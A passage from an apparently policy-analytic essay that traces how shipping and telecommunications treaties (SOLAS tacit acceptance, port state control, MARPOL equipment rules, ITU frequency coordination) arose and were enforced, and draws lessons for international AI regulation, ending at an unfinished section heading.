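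Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, attributes the change partly to which country was leading. Britain had led the earlier efforts with only moderate commitment and influence. The United States then took over, with a much stronger preference for protecting the environment, far more power over other states, and more than fifteen years of failed policies to learn from. On this account, a disaster leads to rules when it prompts action by a government that can get other governments to act.

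### Tacit acceptance

Under the early conventions, an amendment came into force only after a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had accepted it, so a government's inaction had the same effect as a refusal. Because more states kept joining, an amendment normally needed more acceptances than the original treaty had needed. States amended the 1960 SOLAS convention six times between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO none of those amendments received enough acceptances to take effect. Delegates put all of them into a new convention in 1974. It needed ratification by 25 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, and came into force on 25 May 1980 (*International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, 1974), fourteen years after states had agreed the first of the changes.

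The 1974 convention reversed the meaning of silence. Under its procedure of tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reproduces the relevant text, Article VIII, which works as follows:

1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
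2. The committee, which every party to SOLAS may attend for this purpose, adopts the amendment by two-thirds of the parties present and voting. At least one-third of all parties must be there.
3. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, or after another period of at least one year if the committee so decides. It fails if more than one-third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
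4. Six months later it binds every party that has not objected.

SOLAS had 162 parties in May 2016. With that many parties, at least 54 states would have to attend to adopt an amendment, as few as 36 could adopt it, and 55 objections would stop it. Under the tonnage test, a few states with very large fleets could also block an amendment together, however many states with small fleets support it.

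The shortest route from adoption to entry into force takes about 18 months, and the IMO gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time. The IMO's figure is similar to the 1981 estimate for amending an ICAO annex, but it excludes the time experts spend drafting.

A SOLAS party has less freedom to depart from a rule than an ICAO member does. If it doesn't object to an amendment before the deadline, it can escape the amendment permanently only by leaving the convention. It can also exempt itself temporarily, normally for up to a year, and other parties must still recognise its ships' certificates during that time. If it objects outright, other parties need not recognise those certificates on the subject of the amendment.

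Tacit acceptance applies only to the technical annex, except its first chapter. Changes to that chapter or to the articles of the convention still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. New rules on a ship's structure normally apply only to ships whose construction begins after the rule takes effect, so a structural rule can take decades to reach the whole fleet. But tacit acceptance has let states add new subjects quickly, including ship and port security, for which they adopted a code after the attacks of September 2001.

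### The flag state

SOLAS applies to ships that fly the flags of its parties. A ship's flag state must make sure that the ship is fit for service, and it issues the certificates that other countries accept as proof. The flag state is also responsible for punishing offences in international waters. The IMO has no power to enforce the conventions.

The weakness in this arrangement is that shipowners can choose which flag their ships fly. Some countries register foreign-owned ships for a fee, and a registry that inspects strictly risks losing customers to more lenient ones. The Torrey Canyon flew the Liberian flag, although its owner was a subsidiary of an American oil company.

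An airline can't choose which country regulates it as easily as a shipowner can, because the bilateral agreements that govern its routes usually require citizens of its home state to own and control it. A company that can run an AI model from a data centre in almost any country is more like a shipowner in this respect.

### The Amoco Cadiz and port inspections

On 16 March 1978 another Liberian-flagged tanker, the Amoco Cadiz, ran aground off Brittany and spilled 68 million gallons of crude oil. The Paris MoU (2021), the group of maritime authorities that coordinates ship inspections in Europe, says the demand for action began with this spill. Its founding agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, took effect on 1 July 1982.

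European authorities had already agreed to inspect foreign ships two weeks before the Amoco Cadiz spill, in a memorandum signed in The Hague on 2 March 1978, according to i-law. That agreement dealt mainly with living and working conditions on board, according to the Paris MoU's own history. Public anger about the spill led governments to extend the inspections to safety and pollution, but this took more than four years.

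The legal power to inspect also predated the memorandum. Under SOLAS, a port's officers must normally accept a ship's certificates, but if they have clear grounds to believe the ship doesn't match them, they can detain it until it can sail safely. This enforcement by the country a ship visits is called port state control, and it is shipping's main market-access condition. A country that used the power strictly on its own might have lost trade to its neighbours' ports. The memorandum reduced that risk by committing the neighbours to inspect as well.

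*The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* lists 27 member authorities, covering most of coastal Europe and Canada, with Russia currently suspended. Each authority promises to inspect every foreign ship in the highest priority class that calls at its ports. The group also ranks flags as white, grey or black based on three years of inspections and detentions, excluding any flag with fewer than 30 inspections. An owner who picks a badly run registry can therefore expect more trouble in port.

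The memorandum is an administrative agreement, not a treaty, although a 2009 EU directive gives port state control a basis in EU law. Much of the pressure to obey binding rules at sea therefore comes from what began as a voluntary arrangement between officials.

*Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*, from the marine surveyors' institute IIMS, reports that in 2025 the Paris MoU authorities carried out 16,474 inspections, found deficiencies in 9,879 of them and detained ships 688 times. The Paris MoU (2026) reported that the detention rate rose from 4.03 per cent in 2024 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, and that the number of ships banned from the region's ports rose to 19. Fire safety accounted for 16.8 per cent of deficiencies, the largest share of any area.

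Inspectors in the Asia-Pacific carried out a record 35,546 inspections in the same year, and their detention rate fell, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives 8,999 safety examinations and a detention rate of 0.85 per cent.

These rates do not measure how many bad ships there are, because inspectors look hardest at the ships they already suspect, and ports may differ in what they think justifies a detention. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* quotes the Tokyo group's claim that a "strong correlation" between falling casualty and detention rates is evidence that it has been effective. This is weak evidence because any two things that decline over the same years will be correlated. It is safer to conclude that, more than forty years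 after the scheme began, inspectors in Europe still find faults on most of the ships they board, but few of those faults are bad enough to keep a ship in port.

Port inspectors check ships, and the IMO also checks states. Since 1997 it has been able to vet how governments train, examine and certify seafarers. According to an IMO history, a wider audit of how each member state carries out the main conventions became mandatory on 1 January 2016, seventeen years after ICAO began its own mandatory audits. This audit is another case of jurisdictional certification, or close to it. It carries no penalty of its own, so a negligent flag state has more to fear from port inspectors.

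### Why tankers obeyed one oil rule and ignored another

MARPOL included two approaches to stopping deliberate oil discharges, and Mitchell compared them to study what makes states and firms comply with a treaty.

One set of rules limited how much oil a captain could discharge at sea. Within 50 miles of a coast, a discharge could leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a tanker could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Its total for a ballast voyage could not exceed one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity. If every captain had obeyed them, these limits would have ended almost all oil pollution from tankers.

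The other set required equipment. Segregated ballast tanks carry only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water, which leaves less oily water to dispose of. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast, and later ones needed both.

On cost alone, the industry had more reason to support the discharge limits than the requirement for segregated ballast. Oil companies had helped to propose the limits, and Mitchell reports that careful operation could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage that would otherwise have been discharged. Segregated ballast added $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Most shipping states opposed the requirement and agreed largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls,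 which would have cost even more.

Tanker owners fitted the required equipment, but captains often ignored the discharge limits. Mitchell checked compliance with the equipment rules using records of the world fleet, which showed that by the early 1990s well over nine in ten large tankers had the equipment the treaty required for their age. The evidence on discharges was patchier. Oil-company surveys from the 1970s found many tankers discharging far more than the permitted total, and governments brought few successful prosecutions.

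The explanation lies mostly in who could catch a violator and what they could then do. Captains could discharge oil at night, far from land, so a patrol enforcing the limit of 60 litres per mile had to find the slick and connect it to a ship. Even then, only the flag state could prosecute. Inspectors at loading ports could detect a breach of the limit on total discharge per voyage when a tanker arrived with suspiciously clean tanks, but they worked for oil-exporting countries, which had little to gain from delaying their customers. By contrast, an inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had the required equipment, and the port state could detain the ship if it didn't.

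An owner who wanted to evade the equipment rules would also have needed a shipyard to build the tanker and a classification society, the private body that checks a ship's design and condition, to certify it. Mitchell (1994) concludes that the successful rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations", which left fewer to detect and punish.

This comparison is better evidence than studies of treaties usually provide. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that some agreements appear to work only because they address easy problems. Here, both sets of rules addressed the same pollution from the same kind of ship under the same treaty. Rising oil prices gave owners a reason to adopt crude oil washing anyway, but they can't explain why owners paid for segregated ballast. The study is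 less informative about how much cleaner the sea became, because owners who fitted the equipment didn't necessarily use it properly.

For AI, the finding favours requirements that an inspector can check on the system itself. It would be much easier to verify that an AI product keeps logs, or that its users can return to an earlier version, than to verify a promise about how rarely it makes mistakes in use.

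### Double hulls

A double hull leaves a space between a tanker's cargo and the sea, so a collision or grounding may pierce the outer hull without releasing any oil. In the 1970s, the United States tried and failed to persuade other countries to require double hulls. In March 1989, the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil. The following year, Congress required double hulls without an international agreement.

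The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required double hulls on new tankers trading with the United States, including foreign ones. Existing tankers without double hulls had to leave the American trade on a schedule based on their age and size, which the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) sets out. Few large tanker owners could afford to give up the American market. Other countries also had to consider where the old single-hulled tankers would go once they were barred from American ports.

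IMO members amended MARPOL in March 1992 to require double hulls or an equivalent design, and tacit acceptance brought the amendment into force sixteen months later. Its rule for existing ships was more lenient than the American one. Single-hulled tankers could trade until they were 25 years old, or 30 if they carried little enough cargo that the pressure of the sea outside would limit any leak. The National Research Council assumed in its forecasts that every country except the United States would accept this rule. Two more spills, from the Erika off France in 1999 and the Prestige off Spain in 2002, led the EU to push for earlier deadlines, and IMO members brought MARPOL's deadlines forward.

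The switch to double hulls took more than twenty years. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, attributes it largely to American and European pressure, over the objections of critics who expected double hulls to be ineffective and the phase-out to cause turmoil in the market. Similarly, American law required collision-warning devices on airliners before a worldwide rule did. In both cases, the rule in a large market showed that the industry could comply, and a treaty then extended it to operators that the large market could not reach. Anyone who argues that AI needs a treaty therefore has to explain why national rules in the biggest markets would not be enough, or at least why they would not come first.

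### Oil spills and ship losses

Tanker oil spills of more than seven tonnes have fallen by over 90 per cent since the 1970s, according to ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution-response organisation, in Maritime Cyprus' *ITOPF worldwide oil tanker spill statistics 2025* (2026). Spills of more than 700 tonnes averaged 1.7 a year between 2010 and 2016, according to ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics* (2018).

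The improvement has since stopped. Tankers averaged 6.3 spills a year of more than seven tonnes in the 2010s and have averaged 7 a year so far in the 2020s (ITOPF 2026). In 2024 they had ten such spills, six of them large, and lost about 10,000 tonnes of oil (ITOPF 2025). In 2025 they had six, three of them large, and lost about 4,000 tonnes. These figures exclude spills from acts of war.

Ship losses have also fallen. Allianz Commercial's *Shipping losses hit all-time low despite increasing risks for the whole sector* put them at about 200 large vessels a year in the early 1990s and 26 in 2023. The 2023 figure later rose to about 34, judging by gCaptain's *Ship Losses Hit Historic Low Amid Rising Risks*, which gives 27 losses for 2024 and calls this a 20 per cent fall. Allianz Commercial (2026) counts 555 losses from 2016 to 2020 and 350 from 2021 to 2025, a decline of 37 per cent. These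 totals are too high to belong to the same series as the earlier figures, so the two sets can't be joined into a single trend. Allianz Commercial's *$125 billion in vessel and cargo value awaits passage* reports 43 losses in 2025, which may also rise as late reports come in.

It is hard to say how much of this decline the treaties caused. The spill figures barely reflect MARPOL's discharge rules, because ITOPF counts spills from tanker incidents and not the routine pumping of oily water. Double hulls cannot explain the steepest fall in the number of large spills, which came between the 1970s and the 1980s, before new tankers had to have them. Tankers also carried less oil in the early 1980s, which would have reduced spills under any rules.

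GlobalSpec's *Oil spills are less common than ever. Why?* distinguishes between having fewer serious accidents and losing less oil in each. Double hulls and better-placed ballast tanks mainly reduce the amount of oil lost. Satellite navigation, better charts and better weather forecasts prevent accidents, and shipowners would have wanted most of these without a treaty. Oil companies also began to inspect tankers before hiring them, and American law made owners liable for far larger sums after 1990. The National Research Council's review considered international regulations and industry measures, as well as the double-hull law, as possible reasons for the fall in American spills during the 1990s.

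The treaties probably changed tanker equipment more than they improved shipping safety in general. Owners had no commercial reason to install segregated ballast tanks, but almost all of them did once the rule applied. It is less clear that SOLAS reduced the number of ships that sink, because owners lose money when a ship sinks and would have tried to prevent it anyway.

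## Which telecommunications rules are binding, and which are voluntary?

Telegraphy had a permanent international organisation 93 years before shipping did, and no disaster prompted it. In the mid-nineteenth century, telegraph lines stopped at national frontiers because each country used its own equipment and system. According to the ITU, staff at the border wrote out each message, translated it and handed it to colleagues on the other side, who sent it on over their own network.

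From 1849 the states of western Europe made bilateral and regional agreements about equipment, codes and charges. By 1865, according to the ITU, they wanted a single agreement to replace these, and the French government invited them to a conference in Paris. Twenty states signed the first International Telegraph Convention there on 17 May 1865. UN Today's *From the telegraph to digital* lists the convention's results as standard equipment, uniform operating instructions, and common rules on tariffs and accounts. The signatories also founded the International Telegraph Union, which later became the ITU.

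Every signatory wanted its telegrams to arrive, and a state that kept its own code would mainly have cut itself off. This was a coordination problem, in which each party wants to follow the same rule as the others, so an agreed rule needs little enforcement. Such a rule does not strictly need a treaty, but this one became a treaty largely because governments owned most of the telegraphs on the Continent, and governments make agreements with each other by treaty. Britain, whose telegraph companies were still private, took no part.

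### The Marconi company's refusal

Guglielmo Marconi's company supplied ships with radio sets and operators, and it ran many of the coast stations that those ships called. It hoped for a worldwide monopoly, so it refused to exchange messages with ships that used a competitor's equipment. It turned away Prince Heinrich of Prussia, among others, which reputedly led his brother, Kaiser Wilhelm II, to call an international conference.

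The conference met in Berlin in 1903. A draft in the ITU's archive would have allowed governments to license coast stations only to operators that accepted the treaty's conditions. It would also have excluded companies that, in countries outside the treaty, refused to serve ships using a different system. This early market-access condition was aimed at Marconi.

States agreed a treaty at a second Berlin conference in 1906. The American ambassador counted 26 states there (Tower, 1906, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*). The main convention obliged coast stations and ships to exchange messages with each other, whatever system each used, and to give distress calls absolute priority. A supplementary agreement extended the duty to exchange messages to communication between ships. Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not join the supplementary agreement (earlyradiohistory.us).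 Marconi's company was based in Britain and had a contract with Italy.

When the Titanic sank in April 1912, its distress calls brought the liner Carpathia to the survivors. The Californian was closer, but its only radio operator had gone to bed. Seven weeks later, a radio conference that governments had planned since 1906 opened in London, and the sinking changed the delegates' priorities. They moved the duty of ships to communicate with each other into the main convention, so countries could no longer opt out of that duty. They also classified ships' radio stations by their required hours, from a continuous watch to no fixed hours.

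Marconi's refusal prevented interoperability, just as telegraph lines that stopped at the border had, but the incentives were different. Marconi had most of the coast stations, so incompatibility gave shipowners a reason to rent its sets. The industry would not have settled on a common practice until Marconi had either beaten its competitors or lost to them.

### Which ITU rules bind states today

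The ITU's constitution makes two sets of regulations binding on its members. The Radio Regulations govern the use of frequencies and satellite orbits. The International Telecommunication Regulations set general principles for exchanging international traffic and settling the accounts. The constitution leaves military radio largely free of these obligations.

States revise the Radio Regulations at a world conference every three or four years. At the 2023 conference, 151 states signed the revision, according to SatNews (2023). A revision applies provisionally to the states that signed it, and a signatory that stays silent for 36 months after the revision takes effect counts as having consented. Some states limit this provisional obligation. Finland, for example, declared that it accepted provisional application only as far as its national law allowed (ITU, 2012).

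Most of the ITU's technical output consists of voluntary recommendations, such as the H.264 format for compressing video and the X.509 format for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A state can make a recommendation compulsory in its own law, and the Radio Regulations turn some radio recommendations into treaty obligations by referring to them. Recommendations that remain voluntary can still affect how well the treaty works. Engineers get many of their methods for predicting how signals travel from recommendations, and CADE's *Recently approved ITU-R outputs reflect a shift toward more complex radiocommunication environments* notes that small errors in these predictions can lead to significant interference.

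Whether a telecommunications rule is binding or voluntary depends mostly on who is harmed when someone ignores it. A manufacturer that ignores a video standard loses customers because its phones cannot play other people's videos. A radio station that transmits on a neighbouring country's frequency may gain listeners, while the neighbour's listeners get noise. The neighbour can't stop this with a domestic law because the transmitter is abroad, and better receivers may not help because both signals arrive on the same frequency.

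The treaty prohibits harmful interference, which it defines as interference that endangers a safety service such as radio navigation, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts any other radio service operating under the rules. To prevent it, states have to agree in advance who may transmit where.

### How a satellite network gets its frequencies

A satellite company must apply to the ITU through a government, which files the network's frequencies, power, orbital position and service area. Australia filed for AUSSAT-H-160E, a network at 160 degrees east that was to use a new satellite called Optus-11. Later applicants generally have to work around earlier filings.

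The Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's permanent radio staff, then examines the filing. It checks that the treaty permits that kind of service in those frequency bands and that the signals stay within the power limits. It also calculates which other networks the new one might disturb. These tests can be very exact. The ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 96th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2024), for example, records that the Board endorsed the Bureau's practice of disregarding interference that is no more than a thousandth of the receiver's own noise power (−30 decibels).

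The Bureau publishes the request, and states whose networks might face interference normally have four months to respond. They then negotiate directly with the applicant, which may agree to lower its power, point its antennas elsewhere or avoid certain frequencies. The ITU can help but does not set the terms. A state that never answers generally loses its right to complain about the interference later. The Bureau made an exception for Iran from 28 February 2026, treating it as having objected to every filing that might affect it. By July, Iran was sending its own comments again.

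Once the negotiations are over, the government notifies the Bureau of the final frequencies, and the Bureau enters them in the Master International Frequency Register. The treaty then gives the network a right to international recognition, which means other states must avoid causing it harmful interference when they assign their own frequencies. An applicant can register without every agreement, but it must then end any interference it causes to a network whose owner did not agree.

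To keep its place, the applicant must have a working satellite in position within seven years of filing. Australia's deadlines were May 2027 and January 2028, depending on the frequency band. The manufacturer was supposed to deliver Optus-11 in May 2023 but now expects delivery in August 2027, and the satellite would not reach its position until 2029. Australia asked for two more years, citing force majeure, meaning events beyond the operator's control. According to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), the Radio Regulations Board, a panel of twelve elected experts, refused in July 2026 because the operator had knowingly chosen an unproven design.

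The Board also cancels registrations that appear unused. It removed a Brazilian network in 2024 and a Chinese one in 2026 after each government failed to answer an inquiry and two reminders. It sometimes gives more time but imposes a restriction in return. In November 2026, Space Intel Report wrote that the ITU had extended the deadline for Open Cosmos's broadband network but halved the number of satellites.

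### What happens when a state ignores a complaint

The Board is much weaker when a state causes interference and won't stop. In June 2024 it considered complaints from France, Sweden, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Ukraine about interference with television satellites. Some of the interfering signals drowned out the broadcasts, and others replaced them with different content, mostly on channels carrying Ukrainian programmes. Two satellite operators had separately traced the signals to the areas of Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka.

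The Bureau had asked Russia to investigate and received no reply. Russia had earlier told France that Russian monitoring had found nothing. The Board condemned the interference "in the strictest terms", asked Russia to stop it, and told the Bureau to convene a meeting. Three of the complainants had asked the ITU to publicise the case on its website, but the Board considered it too early to do so. A year later, the ITU had further complaints from Sweden and Luxembourg on its agenda.

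Interference with satellite navigation followed a similar course. The ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* collects the Board's decisions on reports from Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania, whose aircraft and ships were losing satellite signals. The Radio Regulations require a state to investigate such reports promptly and reply. Russia did not reply to some of these countries and sent others only an acknowledgement. In March 2025 the heads of the ITU, the IMO and ICAO jointly called for an end to such interference. In July 2025 the Board found that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its own infrastructure, and that its war did not excuse it from its obligations to countries outside the conflict. Lithuania was still reporting interference in July 2026, and the Board again urged Russia to stop.

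Publicity and talks work better when the government wants to settle the dispute. After the Bureau arranged meetings with Jordan and Egypt in July 2025, Israel promised to interfere with satellite navigation only during an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than fifteen minutes at a time. The Board had received no new complaints when it reviewed the case that autumn.

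The Board has had as little success with ordinary radio stations as with deliberate jamming. Some Italian FM stations disturb broadcasts in neighbouring countries and do not follow the frequency plan that states agreed in 1984. In 2024 the Board heard that some interference in Switzerland had returned a few days after Italy and Switzerland had resolved it. An Italian working group had proposed paying stations to switch off. In November 2025 the ITU reported no improvement, and by July 2026 there were new cases. By then Italy had suspended its talks with France because the European Commission had opened legal proceedings over the interference. The Board replied that those proceedings did not release Italy from its treaty obligations.

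Italy is probably the more useful example for AI, because no one there is trying to harm Switzerland. To comply, the government would have to close down or compensate domestic businesses for the benefit of foreign listeners, and the treaty contains no penalty that would make this worthwhile. A rule against unreliable AI products could create the same problem for a government whose own firms make them.

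The Board can take a registration away from a government that has stopped using it, but not from one that uses it in breach of the treaty. Iran has complained since 2023 that people on its territory use Starlink satellite terminals without its permission. The Board agrees that this breaks the rules, and has noted that Starlink can switch off unauthorised terminals and has done so in other countries. But in 2026 the Board concluded that it has no power to suspend the network's frequencies, and could only keep urging Norway, which filed the network, and the United States to act. Member states would have to grant any stronger power, and the Board plans to report the difficulty to their next radio conference, in 2027.

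These disputes make the system look worse than it is, because networks that coordinate successfully rarely come before the Board. Most operators have a good reason to cooperate, since they and their neighbours depend equally on each other's restraint. That reason is weak for a state that has decided to jam signals, or for a broadcaster that loses little when a neighbour interferes with it in return.

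### The split at Dubai in 2012

In December 2012, ITU members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, which they had last changed in 1988. The ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012) reports 151 participating states and 1,275 proposals. According to Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment maker Cisco, the proposals covered subjects including mobile roaming, fraud, numbering, addressing and the internet.

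Only 89 states signed the revised treaty. Another 55 were eligible but did not sign, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012). The non-signatories included the United States, Japan, Kenya, Costa Rica, Colombia and the countries of the European Union. DW (2012) reported that Russia and China supported the revision.

The day before the conference closed, the leader of the American delegation, Terry Kramer, said it would not sign the treaty because of disagreements over spam, cybersecurity and internet governance. He also complained that other governments kept making proposals outside the treaty's scope (Fierce Network, *U.S. refuses to sign WCIT-12 treaty*, 2012). Much of the anger concerned a non-binding resolution that all governments should have an equal role in governing the internet. Opponents saw it as a step towards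 government control of a network that companies, engineers and civil society had largely run without a treaty. A vote on whether to assert states' right to non-discriminatory access to networks then ended hopes of a consensus.

The internet only partly explains the American refusal. CircleID's *Saying No to the ITRs* (2012) recounts that the United States declared in 1947 that it accepted no obligation under the telegraph and telephone regulations. The declaration also rejected some additional radio rules, but not the main Radio Regulations. The United States first signed the telegraph and telephone regulations in 1973, and even then excluded North American traffic. Private companies ran American telephones, so the government had little reason to let a treaty regulate them. It had more reason to accept rules on radio interference, because no company could keep foreign signals out.

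The revised regulations took effect in 2015 for the states that had accepted them, while the others kept the 1988 version. Telephone calls and internet traffic continued to pass between the two groups, which is good evidence that the networks did not need a common treaty text to interoperate. They had commercial contracts and shared technical standards, including the internet's protocols, which are voluntary.

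States still disagree about the future of the regulations. Before the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026, some governments proposed reopening the negotiations and others wanted to stop reviewing the regulations altogether, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The outcome is unclear from the ITU's closing announcement. Governments at Doha agreed to prioritize AI standards for security and interoperability, but such ITU standards are normally only recommendations.

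### When interoperability needs a binding rule

The same technical need for systems to work together has therefore led to treaties in some cases and voluntary standards in others. A binding rule has a clear purpose when someone gains by breaking the common practice and harms others who can't protect themselves with their own laws or by changing supplier. Marconi's refusal met this test for ships that had to rely on his coast stations, and interference between countries still meets it. A choice between two video formats usually doesn't, unless one firm is powerful enough to profit from keeping its rivals out.

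The Radio Regulations cover frequencies, power levels and orbital positions, which engineers can measure, and satellite operators can often locate an offending transmitter. Such measurements let the Radio Regulations Board reject Russia's and Italy's explanations, though they did not make either country comply. To agree on a binding technical rule, governments must also trust that it will remain technical. In 2023, 151 states signed the International Telecommunication Union's radio treaty, compared with 89 for its 2012 telecommunications treaty. Much of the difference came from fear that the 2012 treaty would extend to the internet.

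The case for a common rule against spam is reasonably strong, because a sender pays almost nothing to send a million unwanted messages, while people in other countries pay to filter them. But such a rule requires someone to decide which messages are unwanted, and the United States objected at Dubai that this could open the way to regulating content. An international rule on AI reliability could meet the same objection if inspectors had to judge whether a model's answers on history or politics were correct.

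## Did accidents and interoperability, and not hostile uses, produce these regimes?

The histories of aviation, shipping and radio are full of accidents and incompatible equipment, but they also include wars, hijackings and jamming. Premise 2 of the argument from aviation to AI is that the accidents and incompatibility led to the rules, not the hostile uses. A political science theory partly supports this, because it predicts that governments will easily agree on some kinds of rules and follow them with little supervision. The treaty texts are a separate test, since they show which hostile uses governments chose to regulate.

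### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Suppose two countries want to connect their telegraph lines, but State 1 already uses code A and State 2 uses code B. In each cell below, the first number is State 1's gain and the second is State 2's.

| | State 2 uses A | State 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the codes differ, no message gets through. Once both states use code A, neither can gain by switching alone. State 2's payoff, for example, would drop from 2 to 0. The same is true if both settle on B. An agreement that solves this kind of coordination problem needs no inspectors.

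Now suppose that both countries own tankers that dump oil into a sea they share.

| | State 2 stops dumping | State 2 keeps dumping |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 stops dumping** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State 1 keeps dumping** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever State 2 does, State 1 gains by letting its tankers dump. It gets 4 instead of 3 if State 2 stops dumping, and 2 instead of 1 if State 2 continues. The same is true for State 2, so both keep dumping and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop is worth little unless someone can detect and punish a breach.

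*Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) uses this distinction to explain why international regimes differ. A convention is enough to solve a coordination problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma states need a more formal arrangement that monitors cheating and secures compliance. Stein calls a rule "self-enforcing" only if a state that departs from it is immediately harmed by its own departure, without anyone retaliating. A telegraph code meets this definition, but ICAO's standards meet it only partly, because a government that neglects its aviation inspectors may lose nothing until the FAA or the European Commission acts against its airlines.

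Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of international cooperation, and showed that coordination problems have very different properties.

But states that want a common standard can still disagree about which one to adopt. In the telegraph example, State 1 prefers code A and State 2 prefers code B, so they could argue for years even though either code is better than none. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argues that conflicts over global communications have been of this kind. Governments disagreed about which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes in which no state can do better unless another does worse. He explains the results by the states' interests and relative power. In the dispute over satellite orbits, for example, countries that could launch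 early gained from a rule of first come, first served, while many developing countries wanted positions reserved for them. In 1988 ITU members agreed on a plan that reserves some orbital capacity for every country.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in most agreements governments face both problems in turn. They first bargain over the terms, as in the telegraph example, and then have to enforce them, as in the tanker example. An agreement that will last a long time is easier to enforce, because a cheat has more future benefits to lose, but harder to reach, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. The Chicago conference of 1944 fits this account well. Its delegates had little trouble with safety rules but never agreed on commercial rights, which would have decided for decades which countries' airlines earned the money.

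The theory supports premise 2 better for interoperability than for accidents. Interoperability is often a coordination problem, although Marconi's refusal shows that a dominant firm may prefer incompatibility. Accident prevention is often closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A shipowner who skimps on safety equipment keeps the savings, while passengers and coastal states bear much of the risk. If safety rules enforced themselves, ICAO's audits and port inspections of ships would be hard to explain. Stein expects formal institutions to be more common where states have to enforce a rule.

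### How membership can tip

A treaty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem by giving its members a benefit that outsiders can't have. The economist Scott Barrett has studied this mainly for climate agreements. His *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) describes technologies that are very costly for a country to adopt alone but become worthwhile once enough others have adopted them.

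A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work for a treaty. Joining costs a state *c* and gives it access to the ports or market of each other member, worth *b* per member. If *k* other states have joined, a newcomer gains *bk* − *c*, so it breaks even when *k* = *c*/*b*. With *c* = 30 and *b* = 2, the threshold is 15 other members. A state loses 10 if it joins when there are 10 other members and gains 10 if there are 20.

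In a world of 40 such states, two outcomes are stable. If no state has joined, the first to join would lose 30, so none does. If all have joined, each gains 2 × 39 − 30 = 48 and would lose that by leaving. The same rule can therefore fail completely or become universal, depending on whether membership passes the threshold.

Access also gives states a reason to join when the other benefits reach members and nonmembers alike. Suppose each state that joins makes the sea slightly cleaner, which is worth 1 to every state. Without the access benefit, universal membership would give each state 40 − 30 = 10, but a state that stayed out while the other 39 joined would get 39. Every state would therefore stay out. With the access benefit, joining the other 39 is worth 40 + 78 − 30 = 88, compared with 39 for staying out. *Turning Commons into Clubs* makes this point about shipping, where countries can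 refuse to let outsiders' ships into their ports even though they can't keep outsiders from benefiting from a cleaner ocean.

The early members still take a risk. Barrett's *Getting to Zero* (2022) describes a treaty design that removes it. States first decide whether to take part, and the participants then decide together whether to adopt the new technology, doing so only if there are enough of them to make the remaining states follow. A clause that delays a treaty until enough states have ratified it has a similar effect. In the example, a minimum of 17 members would ensure that everyone gained at least 2 from the day the treaty took effect. The 1974 SOLAS convention had such a clause, which required at least 25 states that together had at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

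In practice, some states matter more than others. If access to one large market is worth 20, a newcomer needs only five ordinary members besides it to break even. This helps explain why American double-hull rules could change the calculation for other countries before any treaty required double hulls.

Oil pollution is Barrett's main historical example. Governments drafted agreements in 1926 and 1935 that never came into force, and a third in 1954 that had no effect because nobody could enforce it. They amended it in 1962 and 1969 with little more success. In the 1970s they turned to equipment standards, which Barrett considers a great success. His explanation, as summarised in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017), is that tanker owners gained more from fitting the equipment as more ports complied with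 the agreement.

Narita and Wagner add that expectations can decide the result when countries act at different times. In their model, the leaders adopt a new technology only if they believe the followers will adopt it later, and the followers have no reason to adopt it unless the leaders already have, so both adoption and non-adoption can be rational. MARPOL had only three ratifications by 1976, which looks like the non-adoption outcome, and pressure from the United States after that winter's tanker accidents probably changed what other governments expected. But this interpretation is made in hindsight. Barrett does not estimate how many ports were needed, and Mitchell's simpler explanation, that inspectors could see the equipment and detain a ship without it, accounts for much of the same evidence.

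Tipping can work whether or not a rule is about accidents. A port can turn away a ship that lacks a security certificate as easily as one that lacks separate ballast tanks. So if accident rules are more common in these regimes, tipping alone cannot explain why.

### What the treaties exempt

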